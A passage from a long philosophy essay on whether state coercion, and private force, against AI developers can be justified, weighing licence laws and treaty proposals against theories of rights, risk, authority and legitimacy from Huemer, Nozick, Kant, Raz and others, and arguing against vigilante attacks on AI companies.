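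States can also be capricious. One reader of the essay accepted that predictable punishment for breaking shared norms is better than vigilantism, but denied that state punishment is always predictable or that private force is always vigilantism. Prosecutors choose whom to charge, and governments make exceptions to their own rules. The reader's main example was the English Civil War of the 1640s. Charles I had raised money without Parliament's consent, and in 1642 he entered the House of Commons with armed men to arrest five of its members. In the reader's view, Parliament's war against him was legitimate because it was faithful to norms the Crown was violating, not because Parliament was already part of the state.

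Suppose a private group announced that it would cut the power to any data centre running more than 10²⁵ operations, gave fourteen days' notice, and left everyone below the limit alone. Its force would be about as easy to predict and avoid as the agency's. Yudkowsky's best answer is that only a few bodies can be allowed to use force this way. If this group may enforce its limit, other groups may enforce different ones, and nobody could keep track of them all. Anderson defends the state's monopoly on coercion partly because people need protection from its unpredictable use by private parties.

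That is a good reason to have only one enforcer in a place, but it doesn't show who the enforcer should be. *You can't trust violence*, an essay on LessWrong, appeals to legitimacy instead, arguing that it is hard to think of a more legitimate use of violence than a government preventing the deaths of everyone alive. An AI company would reply that its model threatens nobody's life.

Predictability should still matter to a deontologist. In the republican tradition that Philip Pettit has revived, people are unfree when they live at someone else's mercy, even if that person rarely interferes, because they always have to stay in favour. A developer has to please an official if their licence depends on that official's opinion, but not if they only have to stay within a published limit. Altman would be even worse off if he had to please every stranger willing to attack him with a petrol bomb. Lawful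 force can therefore be less objectionable than private force even before anyone shows that the state has a right to use it.

### Laws against murder

If lobbying for the licence law is wrong because the law rests on force, lobbying for a law against murder seems equally wrong. Police arrest murderers, courts imprison them, and guards may shoot them if they try to escape. Shapira, who hosts online debates about AI risk, makes a related point when he calls force as a last resort against egregious violations "standard for any governance proposal". If an argument implies that people were wrong to campaign to make marital rape a crime, the argument is mistaken.

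A strict deontologist can reply that laws against murder and rape only protect rights. Force that stops an attacker defends the victim, and Kant thought coercion could be rightful when it prevents a wrong to someone's freedom. This reply draws support from Hughes, who distinguishes laws against wrongful violence, which codify duties people already have, from most laws, which try to change people's duties. Nobody had a duty to stay below exactly 10²⁵ operations until the licence law set that limit.

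The reply defends the campaign against marital rape, but it leaves many other campaigns open to the charge of coercion. Building codes and rules for testing new medicines also create duties that nobody had before. A strict libertarian may be willing to condemn the people who lobbied for them, but most people who find premise 1 attractive would not be. Even a law against murder does more than defend victims, since courts compel witnesses to testify, taxes pay for the prisons, and juries sometimes convict the innocent.

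A speed limit is probably a closer comparison than a murder law. Driving at fifty in a thirty zone usually hurts nobody. The law forbids it because it puts others at risk, and because police can measure speed more easily than they can judge dangerous driving. The limit catches some safe drivers, just as the licence law would catch some harmless training runs. If pedestrians have a right not to face that risk, the speed limit protects rights too, and the licence law might do the same, depending largely on how dangerous unlicensed training is.

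### The force that already protects the data centre

Without the licence law, the state would still use force on Northgate's behalf. Suppose people living near its data centre fear the training run and walk in and switch off the machines without touching anyone. Northgate calls the police, who drag them out, and a court may jail them if they keep coming back. Northgate controls its chips partly because the state will use force against anyone who interferes with them. Laws against hacking and the theft of trade secrets protect its model weights in the same way.

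The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued in 1923 that property law is coercive for this reason. Anderson likewise says ownership rests on an effective system of physical coercion, which makes it possible to constrain people by denying them access to things. This coercion doesn't make property bad. Laws against theft take away one option but give people many others, such as saving and trading, and Hughes thinks people need some property to act without asking permission for everything.

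A libertarian will say that the police who remove the neighbours are only protecting Northgate's rights, as they would be if they stopped a murder. That may be true, but defending it requires a theory of what Northgate owns and how it may use it. John Locke, whose account of property many libertarians follow, held that people could claim land by working on it only if they left enough, and as good, for others. Even a full right to own chips might not include a right to run a computation that endangers the neighbours.

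A better reply for deontologists is that constraints apply to what each person does. The state will protect Northgate's data centre whether or not the advocate lobbies, but the licence law would add coercion that the advocate had asked for. A deontologist can object to that addition while accepting that people are already coerced. But Northgate also asks for coercion when it calls the police. If asking the state to coerce people is always wrong, Northgate should not make that call. If the call is permissible because the police would be protecting Northgate's rights, the advocate can try to argue that the licence law protects rights too.

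## Could force against AI developers be justified if states had no special authority?

An advocate who defends the licence law as a protection of rights will find philosophical anarchists the hardest to persuade. They think the marshals who impound Northgate's chips may do only what any other armed person may do. The law could still be justified on those terms, because almost everyone thinks private persons may sometimes use force.

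### Huemer's lifeboat

Huemer judges the state by the standard most people apply to Sam, who cages neighbours for refusing to fund his charity. By that standard, an anarchist might accept the seizure of Northgate's chips but object to the taxes that pay the inspectors. The agency could partly meet that objection by charging its costs to the companies it inspects.

Huemer allows coercion in an emergency. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the main example in Cato Unbound's *Plausible Libertarianism* (2013). A lifeboat will sink unless most of the passengers start bailing. None of them will, even when you plead with them, so you pull out a gun and order them to bail. Huemer thinks you would be right to do this even if you weren't the captain.

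This permission to use force is narrow. Your plan for saving the boat must be correct, or at least well justified, and its expected benefits must be very large and much larger than its harms. You may use only the least force the plan needs, and you may not also make the passengers pray to Poseidon or give your friend Sally $50. Similarly, a state that relies on this argument may take what it needs to prevent disaster but not, in Huemer's words, "a little extra to buy itself something nice".

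When a reader at Econlib complained about vague phrases like "sufficiently large", Huemer replied that he had no precise account of how much harm must be at stake to justify violating a right. He did give examples of what would prove him wrong, such as a right that we may not violate even to prevent infinite harm, or a case where it seemed fine to violate a right just to prevent something slightly worse. So he treats the rule against coercion as a threshold constraint, which can be overridden only to prevent something much worse than the violation.

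Huemer would coerce the passengers even though they have only refused to help. A developer whose training run might kill everyone is more like a passenger who is drilling through the hull because he thinks there is treasure underneath. Force against the developer seems easier to justify, provided his training run really does pose that risk.

### Useful states with no right to rule

Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, reaches a similar position by distinguishing a state's justification from its legitimacy. A state is justified if it is a good thing to have. It is legitimate with respect to a particular person if it has a right to rule that person and a claim to their obedience, which Simmons thinks normally depends on consent. A business can be honest, efficient and popular without gaining any right to make you a customer. Simmons thinks that some states may well be justified,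 but that none is legitimate with respect to even a majority of its subjects.

He adds that a state that is neither good to have nor legitimate may still be justified in a particular act, because anyone would be justified in doing the same. In his view, even the Third Reich was justified in punishing rapists. Similarly, anyone may push away a drowning swimmer who is about to swamp an overloaded lifeboat.

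So even if Dana has no duty to obey the agency, the marshals may be allowed to stop her, but only because of the danger her training run poses, not because she broke a rule. This makes a fixed legal limit harder to justify, because it can also apply to harmless runs. Suppose Fairlight wants to train a harmless weather model with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the limit. Someone who believes in political authority can say that Fairlight should apply for a licence anyway, because the law requires it. Huemer and Simmons can't give that reason, so they would need evidence that nobody can tell harmless runs from dangerous ones in time, so that any workable plan has to delay every run above some limit until someone has checked it.

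Huemer also rejects some easy justifications for force. *Michael Huemer Responds to Critics, Part 1* imagines a farmer who is the only person who knows how to grow food. Society would collapse without him and would survive his stealing a lollipop from a little girl, but he still may not steal it. Likewise, preventing civil war doesn't entitle a government to enforce a pointless AI law. Nor can the agency justify force by arguing that its terms are so fair that Fairlight would be irrational to refuse them, since an employer may not force you to take even a wonderful job.

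Huemer also doubts that people need coercion to coordinate. Keyboard makers use the same layout without any law, because a maker who moved the keys would lose customers. AI companies, by contrast, could gain by abandoning a standard that the others kept.

### Which AI measures would pass?

California's reporting law uses very little force, but it doesn't easily meet Huemer's standard. He requires very large benefits as well as small harms, and the benefits of a law that missed the year's most alarming incident may not be large enough. The best argument for the law is that nobody can make a well-justified plan without knowing what is happening inside AI companies.

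The licence law could prevent a disaster if the agency can recognise a dangerous run and if stopping it in one country helps. Yudkowsky doubts the second condition, arguing in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that if data centres were legal only in Iceland, a superintelligence built there could kill us just as well as one built in America. If he is right, a national licence law is like making three passengers bail while the rest sit still. An advocate can reply that some of the leading companies are American, so slowing them would delay the danger, or that a national law is a step towards a treaty. These are decent reasons to want the law, but weaker reasons to put Dana in prison now, because the benefit depends on what other governments do later.

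MIRI's draft agreement does better here because it aims to apply worldwide. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Yudkowsky thinks, the draft meets the grave-harm requirement more clearly than any bill in Congress does. It is harder to show that the draft uses the least force necessary. MIRI would say that chip limits alone will fail as algorithms improve, so the research ban is needed too. An anarchist should want strong evidence of that before letting anyone punish people for research.

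If states had no special authority, the proposed moratorium on data centres probably could not be justified, because it would apply to buildings regardless of their use. Supporters who want it partly to hold down electricity prices or protect jobs are also asking for force to be used for goals that are too minor to justify it.

### Liability, proportionality and necessity

In the lifeboat case, the emergency overrides rights that the passengers still have. Force is usually easier to justify against someone who has made himself a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) contrasts the two kinds of case. If you divert a runaway trolley from five people and it kills a workman on a side track, you infringe his right in order to avoid a greater evil. The good you do has to exceed the harm by a wide margin, and many people think you owe compensation. If you kill a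 man who is trying to murder you out of jealousy, you don't infringe his rights at all. He is liable to defensive force, so he has no claim to compensation and may not fight back.

Suppose for now that Dana's run is dangerous. Whether that makes her liable depends on a dispute about a careful driver who loses control of a well-maintained car and will kill a pedestrian unless the pedestrian blows up the car. On one account, the driver isn't liable, because she isn't to blame. Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that she is liable, whether or not she is to blame, because she will otherwise violate the pedestrian's right not to be killed. Jeff McMahan also thinks she is liable, but because she chose to drive knowing that it carries some risk.

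Most AI developers presumably resemble the driver more than the jealous murderer. *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (Bazargan 2016) calls such people minimally responsible threateners, a group that includes people who reasonably but mistakenly believe that a risky activity will do no wrongful harm. On McMahan's view, it matters whether developers know about the risk, and many do. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. McMahan's view therefore has the odd result that a developer who admits the danger may be more liable than one who has never taken it seriously, unless the second is to blame for not looking into it.

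Jonathan Quong defends the driver by arguing that careful driving benefits people so much overall that nobody has a right to have others refrain from it. AI companies could say the same about careful AI research, but they would need to show that the research is worth its risks, which the advocate disputes.

Northgate might also say that a rival would have trained the same model anyway. The encyclopedia describes a relevant case. A man holds his victim down in a bathtub while 110 helpers each pour in a litre of water, and 100 litres are enough to drown her. No single helper makes a difference, yet it seems she may kill one of them if that is the only way to escape. So the existence of rivals doesn't protect Northgate from liability, though it makes it harder to show that stopping Northgate alone would save anyone.

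Liability to defensive force does not justify disproportionate harm. It would be wrong, for example, to use a flamethrower on someone who is about to slap you. Fines and prison are clearly proportionate to a real threat to everyone's life. Harming bystanders is much harder to justify. McMahan, in *The Limits of Self-Defense*, argues that a victim should break a threatener's arm rather than inflict a smaller injury on an innocent bystander. A good AI law would therefore place its burdens on the companies that create the danger, even if spreading them across the public would do less harm in total.

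Force must also be necessary, which depends partly on how well the alternatives work. If killing an attacker gives you a 90% chance of survival and breaking his arm gives you 10%, killing him is probably permissible. If breaking his arm gives you 70%, perhaps it isn't. Similarly, the agency should prefer fines to prison if fines would work nearly as well. The steps against Northgate fit this requirement fairly closely, since arrest came last.

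Self-defence doesn't justify all of Dana's prison sentence, so an advocate of long sentences also needs a theory of punishment. Once nobody will rent her more chips, keeping her in prison no longer stops a training run. It may deter Fairlight, but then the state is harming Dana as a means of influencing someone else, and some philosophers think she is liable to less harm of that kind.

### Threatening only a chance of harm

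The jealous murderer is certainly trying to kill someone, whereas Northgate's run will probably kill nobody. If only actual harm violates rights, then Northgate's run probably violates none. By that standard, a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and gets an empty chamber has done her no wrong, which is hard to believe. But if every risk of harm violates rights, you may not drive to work or light a gas stove in a block of flats. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, in a 2012 survey of work on imposing risk, describe this second problem as one of paralysis.

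Robert Nozick looked for a position in between. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he tries to show how a minimal state could grow out of anarchy without violating anyone's rights. People hire protection firms, and one firm comes to dominate each area. It then forbids outsiders to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable. Anarchists object most to this prohibition, which Nozick defends with two principles.

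The principle of compensation allows people to forbid a risky activity if they compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. In Nozick's example, people who forbid an epileptic to drive should compensate him, perhaps by helping him pay for taxis, because driving is an ordinary and important part of life. But nobody has to compensate a man for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on strangers.

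The other principle is that everyone has a right to resist people who try to impose unreliable or unfair procedures of justice on them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* explains. Clients transfer this right to the dominant firm. The firm compensates the outsiders by offering to protect them too, and thereby becomes a state.

On Nozick's view, the owner of a small cluster who has to move her chips should probably get compensation. Northgate has a weaker claim, because enormous training runs are not an ordinary part of life. We handle many other business risks by letting companies go ahead and suing them if anything goes wrong. Northgate might suggest the same for training its model, but this works only if someone survives to sue. Nozick's second principle also gives Dana some protection, because she could object to an agency that only guesses which runs are dangerous.

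Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, thinks both principles permit too much. Nozick lets the firm forbid procedures simply because it lacks enough information about them, so an unknown risk is enough to justify force. Like the anarchist economist Murray Rothbard, Warren fears that once people may use force against activities they consider risky, almost any tyranny becomes permissible. Warren also finds it strange that someone who flatly refuses the firm's offer still counts as compensated.

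Warren prefers to ask whether someone has begun an aggressive action. An armed robber breaking into your house has begun one, even though you can't be sure the gun is loaded, but a group of known robbers meeting for pizza hasn't, even though the meeting makes a robbery more likely. A training run looks more like the pizza meeting. The unpredictability that led MIRI's drafters to set low limits is the sort of unknown risk Warren doesn't want to count.

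He concedes in a footnote, however, that the idea of aggressive action would not obviously cover bans on drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. A hazardous training run is a dangerous science experiment, so his test does not settle whether force may be used to stop one. Warren also discusses Professor Evil, who has built a machine that will destroy reality at the press of a button. Natural-rights theorists disagree about whether to make an exception for such catastrophes. Warren would allow someone to kill a mad scientist to save the world, but not to torture an innocent child to save it from Martian blackmailers. Dana is closer to the scientist than to the child, though she means no harm and her machine might be harmless.

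After Nozick, more philosophers accepted a right against risk itself, among them Thomson in *The Realm of Rights* (1990). John Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) argues that imposing a risk on people wrongs them by taking away safe options. If I hide traps in a field and you happen to miss them all, you have still lost the chance to cross it safely. A sceptic may doubt that you lost anything, since you crossed unharmed. But Oberdiek's account fits the risk from AI better than it fits most risks because, if Yudkowsky is right, nobody could avoid this one by going somewhere else on Earth.

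### A 1% chance and a 10% chance

Suppose Northgate's run has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. That is 80 million expected deaths, or 800 million if the chance is 10%. Americans have roughly a 1-in-9,000 chance of dying on the roads each year, so a 1% risk is about ninety years of road danger, which Northgate would impose all at once and without asking. If people have any right against being put at risk, this seems to violate it.

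A licence law wouldn't remove all the danger, and it would do some harm. Suppose it halves the risk, which saves 40 million expected lives in the 1% case and 400 million in the 10% case. Suppose it also delays AI-designed medicines by ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so if the medicines would have saved one in twenty of them, the delay causes 30 million deaths. The law then saves about thirteen times as many lives as the delay takes in the 10% case, but only about a third more in the 1% case, which falls well short of Huemer's requirement that the benefits be much larger than the harms.

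The delay figures are invented, and a different guess about medicine could easily reverse the result in the 1% case. But even with accurate figures, a deontologist couldn't decide by comparing expected lives alone. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 expected lives, and a deontologist of Warren's sort would still refuse to torture a child to achieve it. Impounding Northgate's chips is much easier to justify because Northgate, unlike the child, is creating the danger.

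Multiplying the probability of a disaster by the number of deaths also gives strange results when the probability is tiny. If a student's homework had a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, it would carry 80 expected deaths, more than almost any murderer causes. Yet few people would think the police may destroy her laptop. At some point a risk becomes too small or too speculative to make anyone liable to force, however many people it would kill.

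Some deontologists, including many who follow T. M. Scanlon, prefer to compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. A person who faces a 1% or even a 10% chance of death seems to have a weaker complaint than a patient who will certainly die without a medicine that the law delays. Refusing to add up deaths can therefore favour the AI company, though many people will take this result as a reason to let numbers count for something.

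Estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI vary widely. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. The survey and the tournament predate most of today's AI agents, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

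Others think such estimates are too high or mean very little. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that the estimates are guesswork expressed as numbers and that governments shouldn't base policy on them, because there are no past extinctions by AI to count and no accepted theory for calculating the odds. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. Only about 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so.

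These estimates also cover AI development as a whole, whereas Dana is responsible for one run. If a total risk of 10% were spread evenly over a hundred large runs, each would carry about 0.1%. That would still expose everyone on Earth to as much danger as nine years on the roads, but it is a hundredth of the risk assumed in the 10% example. The case for force against Dana is correspondingly weaker, unless her run is much more dangerous than most.

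An advocate doesn't need to be certain of disaster, since Huemer asks only for a well-justified plan. Informed people's estimates of the risk range from under 1% to over 90%, so it seems reasonable to treat the danger as serious enough to justify inspections and temporary stops to suspicious training runs. It is much less clear that the same evidence would justify imprisoning someone who simply disagrees with the agency about the risk.

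### Those who threaten nobody

AI rules would coerce many people who pose no real threat. Under the licence law, these would be mostly companies like Fairlight, with its harmless weather model. MIRI's draft would coerce many more such people. The owner of a cluster of sixteen H100 chips would need about nineteen years to reach the licence law's limit. The drafters want to register clusters only slightly larger than that because people could pool them. The possibility of pooling is a reason to track the chips, but it doesn't make a professor with one cluster liable to force.

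An advocate therefore needs the kind of justification that applied to the workman on the side track. Making the professor move her chips to a monitored facility and compensating her for the trouble seems a small wrong if it is a necessary part of preventing a 10% chance of extinction. Jailing her for publishing a more efficient training method is a much larger wrong, and justifying it would require much better evidence that the publication mattered.

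Patients waiting for treatments are a harder case, because they could die. The law wouldn't attack them, but it would stop other people from developing something that might save them. Many deontologists think preventing a rescue is easier to justify than killing someone directly. Preventing a rescue still needs a strong justification, though, and a patient could fairly ask why the law had to cover medical research. On this view, the medical exemptions in MIRI's draft matter for more than political reasons, because a law without them would use more force than it needed.

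### Why the neighbours may not attack the data centre

If marshals may stop Northgate only because anyone may, it seems the neighbours may stop it too. Huemer accepts the general point in Cato Unbound's *Some Opening Replies*, where he says that a private person may use the same kind of force as a government, in the same situations, to prevent the same violations of rights. An advocate who uses his lifeboat example therefore has to explain why it doesn't also excuse the man with the Molotov cocktail.

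The main argument against attacking AI developers is that it wouldn't work. Yudkowsky points out that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, which he runs, Google would replace him. If one company collapsed, others would buy the chips it had planned to use. Even shutting down 5% of AI research would gain humanity only a little time. Violence may also start conflicts that keep people from cooperating to reduce the danger.

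Some philosophers allow force that can't succeed. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, a man called Wayne is surrounded by killers and can shoot only one or two of them before he dies. Many people think he may shoot, perhaps because he is defending his honour or protesting against the wrong. Wayne has no other options, and the people he shoots are trying to murder him. Someone who attacks an AI company because he is sure AI will kill everyone might see himself as Wayne, but he can still vote, campaign and sue, and the security guard he might burn to death isn't trying to kill anyone.

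Private judgement is also unreliable. A vigilante has usually heard only one side, and he acts before anyone can correct him. Suppose a man's daughter is dying of a disease that AI might cure, and he decides that the people campaigning for a pause are killing her. If sincere belief is enough to justify an attack on an AI company, it also justifies his attack on the campaigners. On Nozick's principle, other people may stop both the father and the company's attacker, because neither has used a procedure that anyone else has reason to trust.

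The licensing agency will make mistakes too, but it has inspectors, hearings and judges who can overrule it. On Huemer's view, these are practical advantages that give the agency no special moral status. A private body with equally good procedures and enough reach to make a difference would also be permitted to use force. No such body exists, so in practice his view rules out private attacks. Anyone who thinks such attacks are wrong even where they would succeed has to explain why a state may do things that an equally competent private group may not.

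## What do theories of legitimacy let a state do that a private person may not?

Suppose a private group called Safeguard hires the licensing agency's best inspectors, copies its rules and hearings, and grows large enough to stop any dangerous training run in the country. Huemer's view would let Safeguard send armed men to Northgate's data centre. Most people think only the state may do that, but they need a reason that applies even to people who never wanted the law. So suppose also that an elected legislature passed the licence law after Northgate and Fairlight had both testified against it.

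### Consent

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, and that each has a right to punish those who break the moral law. Private punishment works badly because everyone judges their own case, so people agree to transfer the right to a government and to accept what the majority decides. If Northgate joined a society on those terms, it must obey the licence law even though it testified against the law. Safeguard can't demand the same obedience, because Northgate never agreed to accept Safeguard's decisions.

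Few people have ever expressly agreed to be governed, so Locke also counted tacit consent, which someone can give just by travelling on a country's roads. David Hume replied that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language has no free choice about leaving. Hume compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's rule just by not jumping into the sea.

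Hume's reply is less convincing for companies. Northgate asked the state to incorporate it and got limited liability in return, which protects its investors' savings if it goes bankrupt. It could also move abroad more easily than a peasant. Dana made no such bargain by being born, and the law's final threat is against her personally. A defender of consent could say she accepted the rules when she chose to run a company in a regulated industry. That is plausible for chief executives, but much less so for a graduate student who tries a training method at home. Staying in a country also becomes weaker evidence of consent as more countries adopt the same rules.

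According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke thought that even real consent could not legitimize a government that suspends natural law. But he allowed the legislature to regulate people's conduct for the public good, so a Lockean could accept a cautious limit that also applies to Fairlight's harmless weather model.

### Kant on disputed dangers

Immanuel Kant tried to justify the state's use of force without relying on anyone's actual consent. For Kant, a person is free when what she does with her body and property does not depend on someone else's choice. Ripstein, in *Authority and Coercion*, explains Kant's claim that rightful coercion is a "hindrance of a hindrance" to freedom. If you grab my coat, you interfere with my freedom, and I may pull it back. I may also reclaim it after you have walked off with it, even if you took it by honest mistake. My force protects freedom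 because you had no right to the coat.

Not every harm interferes with freedom in this sense. Ripstein imagines someone growing porcini mushrooms in the shade of a neighbour's dilapidated garage. If the neighbour pulls the garage down, he ruins the mushrooms but doesn't wrong the grower, who had no right to the shade. He does wrong the grower if he spews toxic waste onto the grower's land. An illustrator who loses her customers to an AI model is like the grower who loses his shade, though a Kantian state would have to support her if she became destitute. People whom a model might kill are more like the grower whose land is poisoned, and the licence law is meant to protect them.

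Nothing so far stops Safeguard from doing the hindering. Kant's case for a public authority is that private persons can't settle what their rights are. Ripstein (2009), in *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, sets out the argument in three parts, each of which calls for a branch of government:

- One person's claim to a piece of land can't by itself put everyone else under a duty to stay off it. A legislature has to make the rules of ownership in everyone's name.
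- Nobody has to respect other people's property without some assurance that they will respect his. An executive has to provide it by enforcing the rules.
- People who accept the same rules can still disagree about how they apply. Courts have to decide.

The third problem fits AI best. Rights require people to take adequate care not to injure each other, but don't specify how much care is adequate. If I only had to do my best, your safety would depend on my abilities, and if you could set the standard, my freedom would depend on how nervous you are. Kant thought this problem would arise even among people of perfect good will, so better intentions at AI companies wouldn't solve it.

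Dana sincerely believes her training run is safe, but her neighbours just as sincerely believe it could kill them. With no public judge, they may treat the run as an attack, and she may treat their raid on the data centre as one. Ripstein writes that a person facing apparent aggression in such a situation may "shoot first and ask questions later". More evidence about the model might end the dispute, but that evidence may not exist until the run is over.

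The state has to set a standard that binds both, such as 10²⁵ operations, but it doesn't have to know which of them is right. This also explains why Fairlight should apply for a licence even though its weather model is harmless, which Huemer and Simmons found hard to explain. If Fairlight could exempt itself, other people's safety would depend on Fairlight's opinion of its own work. Safeguard has the same defect, because its inspectors, even if they are excellent, are one more party to the dispute.

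Kant's account also favours acting before the harm occurs, because compensation can't restore the dead. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* argues that direct regulation of risk fills the gap that lawsuits leave, and that American environmental and workplace rules on irreparable injuries often require more precaution than cost-benefit analysis would. In *Nonconsequentialist Precaution*, Morgan-Knapp raises the hard question of how much more to require for fracking, nuclear power and geoengineering. A Kantian can't demand zero risk, because then nobody could build anything. So a ceiling that bans all large AI training runs, with no chance to show that one is safe, is harder to defend than a licence. Defending the ceiling would require evidence that nobody can yet tell which runs are safe.

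An anarchist will object that a legislature is also just a group of people, so when 51 senators outvote 49, the result is the will of 51 senators rather than of everyone. Ripstein replies that the law separates the people who make a rule from those who enforce it and those who apply it to Dana, so none of them simply imposes their own choice on her. Rejecting this arrangement wouldn't avoid imposition, because letting each company judge its own runs would impose the companies' judgement on the neighbours. This is a good answer to Dana, but a less good one to someone who would accept a judge but wants a different one, such as an arbitrator whom both sides choose.

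The reply also depends on a real separation of powers. Ripstein treats an executive that makes its own rules as a form of despotism. MIRI's draft agreement would let an official tighten the training limits overnight, and that power comes close to despotism unless the statute defines when he may use it and a court can quickly overrule him.

### Votes, juries and experts

Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people disagree about justice partly because they understand their own interests better than other people's and tend to favour their own. He thinks the fair way to decide is a procedure that gives each person an equal say and lets everyone see that they count equally. Someone who ignores the result because he is sure he knows better treats his own judgement as worth more than his fellow citizens'.

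On this view, the licence law binds Northgate because its staff had the same votes as everyone else and lost. If Safeguard enforced an identical limit, it would be treating Dana as an inferior, because nobody outside Safeguard had any say in the limit.

Critics reply that citizens' influence is far from equal in practice. AI companies can pay lobbyists and fund campaigns, and their opponents often can't match them. But Northgate can hardly raise this objection, because the inequality favored it and it still lost. The objection is more serious for a law that the largest companies helped write to keep out smaller rivals. Christiano accepts that democratic authority weakens when the same minority always loses, and a small lab might be in that position even if Northgate isn't.

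David Estlund thinks equality alone can't explain legitimacy, because tossing a coin would also treat everyone equally. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he compares democracy to a jury. A guilty verdict after a fair trial permits the state to imprison the defendant, and a private person who thinks the jury got it wrong may not break him out of jail. The verdict has this force partly because trials do better than chance at finding the truth. In the same way, a democratic law can be binding even if it is mistaken, as long as the procedure tends to do better than chance and is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. The agency could therefore enforce a limit that the legislature set at 10²⁵ even if 10²⁶ would have been wiser.

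Accuracy can matter without entitling experts to rule. *Authority and Expertise* notes that most people reject the "epistocratic claim", its name for the view that experts' superior knowledge entitles them to political authority. Estlund rejects it because reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. Some trust Yudkowsky on AI and others trust LeCun, and no referee is acceptable to both groups. Yudkowsky or Northgate's chief scientist could be right about everything and still not be entitled to command anyone.

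Voters can do worse than chance. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, quotes Estlund's admission that people with systematic prejudices could easily do worse than a coin flip on questions of race or sex. Voters might make systematic errors about AI too, because they have watched too many films about killer robots or because they assume experts always exaggerate. Estlund's reply has to be that democracy does modestly better than chance over many decisions, with help from public debate and opportunities to correct mistakes. Voters can correct an overly strict licence law at the next election, but not an extinction. This is a reason to err on the strict side for now and to give strict laws an expiry date.

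### Must the regulator know better?

In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He answers that authority should serve the people under it. Normally, someone has authority over you if you would comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by following their orders than by trying to follow those reasons yourself. Rondel cites Jeremy Waldron's example of a driver who travels more safely and efficiently by keeping to New Jersey's speed limits than by working out the best speed for each stretch of road.

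An order from such an authority replaces most of the driver's own reasons. If the agency has authority over Dana, she shouldn't weigh its refusal against her own good safety test results and train the model anyway, because the agency's decision was supposed to take those results into account.

But Dana's engineers probably know much more about her model than any official does. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz accepts that an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. Can AI companies claim the same exemption?

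Companies may do better to obey an agency that knows less than they do and makes more mistakes. Suppose companies plan 100 large runs, of which ten are dangerous. Their engineers recognise nine of the ten, but managers who fear losing to rivals cancel only four. The agency's less expert staff recognise seven, and also refuse twelve of the ninety harmless runs. Left alone, the companies make the right decision 94 times, compared with 85 for the agency, but they allow six dangerous runs and the agency allows only three. If allowing a dangerous run is more than four times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the companies would do better to obey the agency.

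The figures are made up, and an agency that mostly guessed would fail the test. But the example shows that a regulator can have authority over a company that knows more than it does, if the company is under pressure to ignore what it knows. A regulator can also make Northgate's rivals stop, which Northgate can't do however well it understands its own model. An agency that receives incident reports from every company may understand the industry better than any of them, even if it understands each model less well than the model's developer does. A reporting duty can therefore help a regulator earn the authority to issue licences.

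The main problem with Raz's account is that giving good guidance seems different from having a right to give orders. Raz mentions a financial expert who makes the right decision about selling shares in 20% more cases than he does. He would be wise to listen, but the expert may not fine him for ignoring the advice. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, argues that Raz offers "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. Scott Hershovitz makes the related objection in *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* that Raz's test doesn't capture when a democratic government is legitimate. If Safeguard's inspectors are better than the state's, Raz's test seems to favour Safeguard, regardless of who won the election.

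Raz later added that authority covers only matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. This answers the shares example, because people have good reason to manage their own money. It doesn't help Dana, because her right to decide for herself matters less when the decision could kill other people. Against Safeguard, Raz would have to say that a political authority needs the power to coordinate everyone, and the state already has that power. That is a practical advantage, much like those Huemer accepts.

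Case-by-case authority also creates a problem for enforcement. Quigley (2023) argues in *Against Deference to Authority* that this piecemeal approach is in deep tension with other central parts of Raz's account. Before obeying a regulator, each company may have to judge whether it is an exception, and Dana is sure that hers is. Morris suggests in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Michael Huemer on the State's Political Authority* that a state with authority may normally coerce those who disobey it. If Northgate really were an exception, the marshals would lack that justification and could rely only on the danger of the run.

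### Rescue and the rowing boat

Christopher Heath Wellman bases legitimacy on the duty to rescue. Most people think you may take someone else's car if that is the only way to get a dying stranger to hospital. The stranger's serious peril and the moderate burden on the owner together outweigh the owner's right to the car. Wellman argues that states rescue everyone from the violence and chaos of life without them, and could not do this if people were free to opt out. He concludes that a state may coerce each person for the sake of the others. Dana can't object that she would be perfectly safe without the agency, because the law is there to protect other people from her run.

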